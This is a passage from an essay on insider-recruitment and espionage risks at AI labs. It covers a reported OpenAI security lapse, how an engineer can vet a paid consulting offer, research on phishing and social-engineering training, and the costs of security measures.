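*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites five people who said that employees had raised security concerns and asked for tighter controls since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. They said some employees came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Most of the company's code was in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and does not store model weights in the shared one.

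If the five people are right, the shared code made almost any OpenAI engineer worth cultivating. An intelligence service that befriended someone working on a minor product could have asked about the main models. AI agents can also now search a mass of code that used to be too confusing for an outsider. According to one of Reuters' sources, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

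Ma reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also more than doubled their counterintelligence hiring since last year, and that Nvidia has hired 16 people for such work in 2026. Nobody has published what the new staff have prevented.

### Answering one offer of paid advice

Suppose an engineer who keeps training runs going at a frontier lab receives this message: "I manage research projects at a small advisory firm. A client is looking at how AI companies recover when large training runs fail, and would value an hour of your time. We can pay $600. I'm easiest to reach on Signal, and the client needs answers by Friday."

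An honest consultant could have written the message, and on the assumptions used earlier for recruiters' messages, the sender would still very probably be honest despite the request to use Signal. But the engineer only has to decide whether to take the call, not whether the sender is a spy.

The researcher should start by verifying the sender independently. She can find the firm in a company register or through someone she already knows, then call a number she found that way instead of one in the message. If the sender uses a real person's name, she can ask that person through another channel. A successful check shows that the firm exists and that the sender works there, but the sender may be an honest employee whose client is lying.

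So she also needs to know who will ultimately receive her answers. A genuine expert network may refuse to say, so a refusal is weak evidence of bad intent. It is still a good reason to decline, since she can't check for a conflict of interest without knowing who the client is. If the firm does name the client, she can ask it to confirm in writing that the client is not acting for anybody else. A liar would sign that, but the lab would then have a false statement to investigate.

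Her duties of confidentiality may settle the matter sooner. Her contract might forbid paid outside work. If it doesn't, the lab's lawyers can tell her whether the subject is too close to her job. Here it plainly is, because she spends her days recovering failed training runs, and an hour of truthful answers would mostly describe her employer's methods. She should say no even if the client turns out to be a pension fund. This check protects her best because it doesn't depend on finding out who sent the message.

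A researcher who is approached should save the message and the sender's profile and note the dates, because Signal can delete messages automatically and the owner of a fake profile may take it down if they become nervous. The NPSA's last two steps are to report the contact and then remove it. If she removes it first, the security team may have nothing to examine.

She should report the offer before replying or, if she has already replied, as soon as she becomes uneasy. She doesn't need to keep the conversation going to find out more. The security team can compare her report with others, and may discover that the same client has written to four of her colleagues about four parts of one system. To get such reports early, a lab has to promise that nobody will suffer for an honest mistake, including someone who took the call and said too much. The promise can't cover anyone who knowingly sold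 secrets. The lab can also tell people what came of their reports, as Google did with the engineer who had been approached at a gym.

Reviewing a report of every offer would take a security team a lot of time. If 3,000 employees each received one paid offer a month and reported it, the team would get 36,000 reports a year. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 6,000 hours, more than three people's working time. If one offer in 2,000 were hostile, the team would be looking for 18. A lab could ask employees to report only offers that touch on their own work or hide the client. If a tenth of offers fit that description, reviewing the reports would take 600 hours, but the team would miss any hostile offer that began with a harmless subject.

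### Experiments on security training

The agencies have published very little about whether their campaigns work. In the Government Security Profession's *Think Before You Link to the Civil Service and beyond* (2021), a British official reported that a short run of LinkedIn adverts had drawn more than 85,000 views. That figure measures how many people saw the advice. The number who later refused a suspicious connection would be far more useful but also much harder to collect.

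The best experiments on security training concern phishing, where a researcher can send a fake email and count the clicks. The largest recent one is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues. Over eight months they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Some of the people who clicked got training on the spot, and a control group got none. The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Having recently completed the yearly security course made no significant difference to the failure rate.

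The content of the email mattered much more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update a password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page. Employees who finished an interactive version did better later, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training people immediately after they clicked on a phishing email did not make them more resistant, and seems to have made some of them more likely to click again, perhaps because they thought the company was protecting them. But employees who had a button for reporting suspicious emails kept using it throughout, and enough of them reported emails quickly for the company to spot new campaigns early.

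Some smaller Dutch experiments are closer to cultivation because a person deceived the participants directly. In *The Persuasion and Security Awareness Experiment* (2015), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues sent strangers to ask 118 university employees for their office keys. Among employees who had received no warning, 62.5% handed them over, compared with 37% of those who had seen an awareness campaign. This effect was much larger than in the phishing studies.

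The effect may not last. In a later experiment by members of the same group, callers told 48 employees that their computers were sending spam and that they should download a program to fix it. Of the 26 who had received no warning, 12 complied, compared with only one of the 11 warned a week earlier and six of the 11 warned two weeks earlier. With groups this small, the differences could owe much to chance. But if the result is roughly right, a yearly briefing would protect people for only a small part of the year.

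Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017) tested something similar to elicitation. They stopped 278 people in a Dutch shopping district and asked them to fill in a questionnaire that requested personal details. About 79% gave their email address and 43.5% gave part of their bank account number. Warning people beforehand not to share such information made no significant difference. An AI engineer has more reason than a shopper to be careful, but many of the questions she is asked will sound less sensitive than a request for a bank account number.

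### From one click to a long acquaintance

These results only partly apply to slow cultivation, because someone in a long correspondence has many more chances than a phishing victim to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a cultivator needs six exchanges to get what he wants, and at each one his target has a 10% chance of becoming suspicious enough to report him. The chance that she reports him at some point is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). If training raised the chance at each exchange to 15%, the total would rise to 62%, so a modest improvement would be worth having.

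This calculation assumes that people judge each exchange independently, which makes the training look more effective than it is. Burkett's principles of commitment and liking suggest that people who have accepted a fee and enjoyed five conversations are less likely to doubt the sixth. If people mostly become suspicious in the first exchange or not at all, later exchanges add little to the chance that they will. Training would then have to work on the first message, when the cultivator has asked for nothing improper and there is least to notice.

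The advice is also meant to do more than help people recognise an approach. Jinchao Wei, the US Navy sailor, sold secrets even though he had suspected espionage from early on. The US armed forces require counterintelligence training every year, so he probably had the information he needed. Teaching people to recognise spies will do little to deter someone who already suspects espionage and wants the money.

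A lab could test its own training cheaply by training a randomly chosen half of its staff now and the other half in three months. In between, it would hire outsiders to send everyone harmless offers of consulting work. With about 435 people in each half, the lab would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 5% to 10%. It would also need to send offers that a sensible employee should accept, such as an invitation to give a public talk, because otherwise a course that merely made people ignore all strangers would look like a success.

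Staff might resent the deception, and six months of fake friendship would be much harder to justify than a single fake offer. Slow cultivation may therefore remain the hardest approach to test, even though it is the one labs most need to know about.

### Former staff, contractors and small firms

Most of this advice reaches people while they work for an organisation with a security team. An engineer who leaves a lab still has a duty of confidentiality but can no longer ask that team whether a message is suspicious. In *Online Targeting of USG Employees* (2025), the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned former as well as current government employees about fake consultancies and headhunters, and told them how to report approaches to the FBI. A lab could give departing staff a contact address and answer their questions for a few years. Expert networks often prefer people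 who have left, so former staff probably need the help more than current staff do.

Contractors are harder to reach with security advice, because a data worker may not know which lab she is working for and may leave within a month. Labs could require the companies they hire to pass warnings to workers and reports back to the lab. One of the people who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model was a contractor, which suggests that a lab's own training can miss people who know useful things about the lab.

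Small firms are short of security specialists as well as money. Ma reports that Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security company, told Reuters that AI firms had "snapped up a lot of security talent" and that demand exceeded supply. A startup with five employees can't match the labs' salaries, and a specialist is harder for it to recruit once a lab has hired them. Small firms could share one adviser, perhaps through an investor that has funded 30 of them.

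Family and friends get almost no advice at all, although the Canadian government warns that foreign services try to recruit them too.

### What caution costs

Security measures slow research down. When engineers can't see one another's code, they repeat work and miss mistakes that a colleague elsewhere in the company would have caught. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. On the earlier estimate, one good algorithmic secret might be worth about two and a half months to a lab, so losing a month to new restrictions would give up nearly half of that. The delay could easily be worth it if the restrictions covered a few very valuable methods, but probably not if they covered everything.

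Training engineers to ignore strangers would also make hiring harder for every lab, including the one that paid for the training, because labs find many of their staff by sending unsolicited messages. Labs could reduce this problem by making genuine messages easier to check, for example with a public page where candidates can confirm that a recruiter works for the company.

The advice about honey traps also risks discrimination. Some companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad, according to IANS. In California, a rule like that could break state law, which bars employers from treating people differently because of their sex or marital status. It would also be bad security, because married men have affairs too, and in OpenAI's own training story the operatives sent men when the women failed.

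Such advice would harm women in AI who have done nothing wrong. A woman who asks a man a detailed question about his poster and suggests continuing over lunch is doing what people go to conferences to do. If his employer has told him to be wary of strangers who take an interest, he may answer her vaguely and then have lunch with a male stranger who asked the same thing. The Canadian list has a similar weakness, because it includes an attractive profile picture as a sign of a fake recruiter, and many real recruiters have one.

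Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, gave Fortune a better set of signs, which Ma repeats. He would watch for a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. These are all behaviors, so they apply equally to a man on LinkedIn and a woman at a gym. O'Neill was talking about executives, who he thinks may be too emotionally invested to listen by the time anyone warns them. He wants companies to give other people a way to step in, though it takes some courage to warn a boss.
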